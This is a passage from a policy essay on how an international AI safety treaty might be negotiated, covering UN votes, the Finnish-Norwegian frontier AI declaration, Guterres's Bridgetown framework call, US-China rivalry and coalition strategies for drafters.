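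Majority support has not changed this. In the autumn, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC says 163 states supported the resolution. Human Rights Watch considers a binding treaty unlikely under the CCW because of the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. As an alternative, it has pointed to the independent processes that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

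Supporters who chose that alternative would have to decide which text to take with them. Russia and the United States agreed to the September elements, but only because those two had already removed much of what the majority wanted. An earlier version of the rolling text would be stronger but would lack their agreement. Anyone preparing a model AI treaty for consensus talks should expect the same choice and keep a clean copy of the text from before the final week.

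### Openings for a general AI treaty

Autonomous weapons are a narrow subject, and no official body has a mandate to negotiate a general AI safety treaty at the UN. Several governments started asking for something of the kind in September 2026. That month, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Lawyers can start on a model text now, because writing one requires no mandate.

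Singapore came closest to CIGI's proposal. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries should consider every possibility, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). In the same debate, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework.

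Garekar's headline goes a little further than the minister did. The minister asked states to explore a convention but did not submit a text or ask for a negotiating mandate. He also thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. A team with a draft like MIRI's would find little support in his speech. The speech fits the CIGI design much better.

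More governments support the September declaration on frontier AI, which Finland and Norway led. It had 22 signatories at its launch, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed by a UN summit in November, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The declaration calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation of models, common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents.

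Its organisers made it easy to sign by leaving out any call for a pause and not saying what form a new institution should take. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally favours a UN agency like the one for nuclear energy, but left this out to avoid losing governments that are wary of the UN. Even so, Britain, France, Italy, Poland, the United States and China were not among the original signatories.

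A declaration of this kind gives drafters a list of governments to approach and a set of duties those governments have already endorsed in general terms. A model article on incident reporting could take one sentence of the declaration and add a deadline for reports, a definition of an incident and a named recipient. If a signatory then objected to the article, the drafters would learn how committed it was to the duty it had endorsed.

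The most recent opening for official negotiations came on 23 November, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone, according to *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* in the Mexican newspaper Noroeste.

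Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems. It would not be a treaty. Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper found no evidence of American or Chinese commitments. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how seriously to take the deadline.

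Even a voluntary framework could help a later treaty, because officials would have to agree on what counts as a test or a serious incident, and negotiators could then copy those definitions. The framework could also become an excuse to go no further, the danger Villalobos and Maas saw in vague conventions.

The Bridgetown meeting produced at least one idea that few drafters in rich countries had considered. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to be able to cut off access to an AI model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. She also thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. Both could become treaty articles that would give small states a direct benefit from joining, and sellers could comply without revealing how they train their models.

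### What stands in the way

The day after the summit, or two days after by some accounts, a UN General Assembly committee approved a much milder text, a draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

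The resolution would create no binding rules. It supports two existing UN projects (an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance) and covers only non-military uses. According to the Russian outlet CNews, Russia introduced it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and wanted to widen developing countries' access to AI and prevent a few firms and states from monopolising it. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

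Several of the 57 governments that voted against the text seem to have cared at least as much about who proposed it, and how, as about its wording. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion there had begun. Norway also voted against, although it leads the call for control of frontier AI. The 57 votes should therefore not be counted as opposition to an AI treaty.

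An earlier vote supports this reading. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China. Most Western governments therefore accept UN work on AI, though many will not accept a Russian text about it. A model treaty's sponsor needs the trust of both groups.

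The split also matters for voting rules. Treaty conferences often adopt a text by a two-thirds majority of the states voting, and abstentions usually don't count. In November, 136 states voted for or against the resolution, so under that rule it would have needed 91 votes and failed by 12.

The United States objects to more than the choice of sponsor. In February, an American delegate called the scientific panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. She added that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States also voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States feared a step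 toward "centralized control over a critical technology".

If the United States sees a panel that only writes reports as overreach, it will not accept an agency that licenses models. It objects to who makes the decisions, so weaker obligations may not satisfy it. Drafters might do better with a text that lets national regulators make every decision about their own countries' companies and limits the international body to comparing the regulators' methods.

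China is more supportive of common rules at the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September for limits and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of using AI to keep their technological lead through monopoly. China risks little by taking this position as long as the United States refuses to negotiate. But at the preparatory meeting on autonomous weapons, where a real mandate was at stake, China's delegate asked for a "mutually acceptable" one, which lets any opponent block it.

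Meanwhile both powers are recruiting partners. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). They include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. The count of 38 in Perfil's commentary presumably includes states that joined later.

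The American side has drafted a letter to the 35 countries and regions that signed its statement on AI opportunity in June. The letter warns them that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica, the American grouping on chips and minerals, and similar initiatives with conflicting expectations. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it reads, according to Outlook India. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both sides' initiatives.

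The wording of that letter matters for a treaty team. Washington might see a convention that promises members access to AI technology as a competitor to its own grouping, and Washington's partners might stay away. A convention that covers testing and incidents, but not the chip trade, would be easier to join from either side. But many poorer states would lose their main reason to sign, so the benefit-sharing protocol may have to wait until the safety protocol has some members.

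### Choosing a route

Governments could reach a treaty through UN talks open to all states, through an agreement between the United States and China, or through a coalition of other states that those two countries could join later.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness | What drafters could offer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN talks | Every country has a say | Slow, and the United States objects to UN control | A framework convention with general duties |
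| US–China core | Covers the two leading AI powers from the start | Neither has agreed to limits, and others have little influence | One narrow article, such as incident reporting |
| Coalition of other states | Can begin without either power | Cannot limit training in the United States or China | Testing and audit rules tied to market access |

The main argument for the UN is legitimacy. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI governance before. These countries will live with the risks, and their help is necessary if a treaty depends on every government watching for hidden data centres.

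However, the UN has a poor record of keeping rivals in one process. After talks on cybersecurity deadlocked in 2017, the General Assembly set up two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States, as The Indian Express recounts. Both groups reaffirmed the same eleven voluntary norms in 2021, and neither produced a treaty. The November vote suggests that AI talks could split in the same way.

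Under consensus rules, the United States could block a treaty, as states have done in the autonomous-weapons talks. Majority voting would probably lead it to stay away, as it did from the nuclear ban negotiations. A universal negotiation can therefore settle general principles, but it is unlikely to produce a training cap that the main AI powers obey.

An agreement between those powers would solve the coverage problem. At their summit on 24 September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. The two governments also planned a dedicated dialogue on AI for November. Lee Jae-min, a law professor in Seoul, thinks safeguards like the hotline may be the minimum common ground available while a global agreement takes years (Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*).

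The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two rivals can draft a treaty that most of the world eventually joins, provided they leave room for others to bargain. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 nations. Other states then pressed for changes and obtained commitments on disarmament talks and access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature less than a year after the drafts were submitted.

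In 1967, though, both powers already wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty let them keep their own. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain the two powers themselves. Trager sees little hope at present that they will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Private drafters can still prepare one or two articles for talks between the two powers, through Track II meetings if necessary, and a smaller request is more likely to be accepted.

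The remaining option is the coalition. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the CIGI proposal, has since argued for a coalition of willing middle powers at *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, a public Trajectory Labs event in Toronto. The group behind the Finnish-Norwegian declaration is an obvious place to start. French President Emmanuel Macron has also gathered support for a Paris Call for AI Security from 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He thinks companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

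This is close to LaForge and Orr's plan. According to PYMNTS, they want middle powers to arrive at the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva with a common agenda and clear red lines for frontier AI. A model text would be useful there, since shared agendas usually break down when drafting begins.

A coalition could require outside tests for any model that companies sell to its citizens, including American and Chinese ones. But it could not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it only in its own country, or inspect a secret government project. A member government that depends on American chips may also drop a testing rule if the United States threatens to cut off supplies, much as states bordering Russia dropped the ban on landmines when they felt unsafe.

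For now, the coalition looks like the most practical route to binding duties. It doesn't rule out the other routes. A member could have the UN circulate the coalition's text while American and Chinese officials borrow its article on incidents. A standards body like Trager's could do part of the same work without a treaty. The main risk is that middle powers will write a text that suits only them.

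Drafters can reduce that risk through the conditions for entry into force. The duties on testing and incident reporting might take effect once 15 states have ratified. The training cap would not take effect until the United States and China had both ratified too, because before then it would restrict only countries that train few frontier models. Either country could ratify first, knowing that the cap would not bind it until the other had ratified.

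The leading powers would probably demand changes before joining, as the United States did in Oslo. The mine-ban group could refuse because a ban that didn't cover American mines was still worth having. An AI coalition would have less freedom to refuse, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. It should decide early which terms it is willing to reopen. For example, it could negotiate the level of the cap and the seats on the council, but not independent testing. If the members wait to decide until the United States or China asks to join, each will be tempted to offer its own concessions in return for chips or market access.
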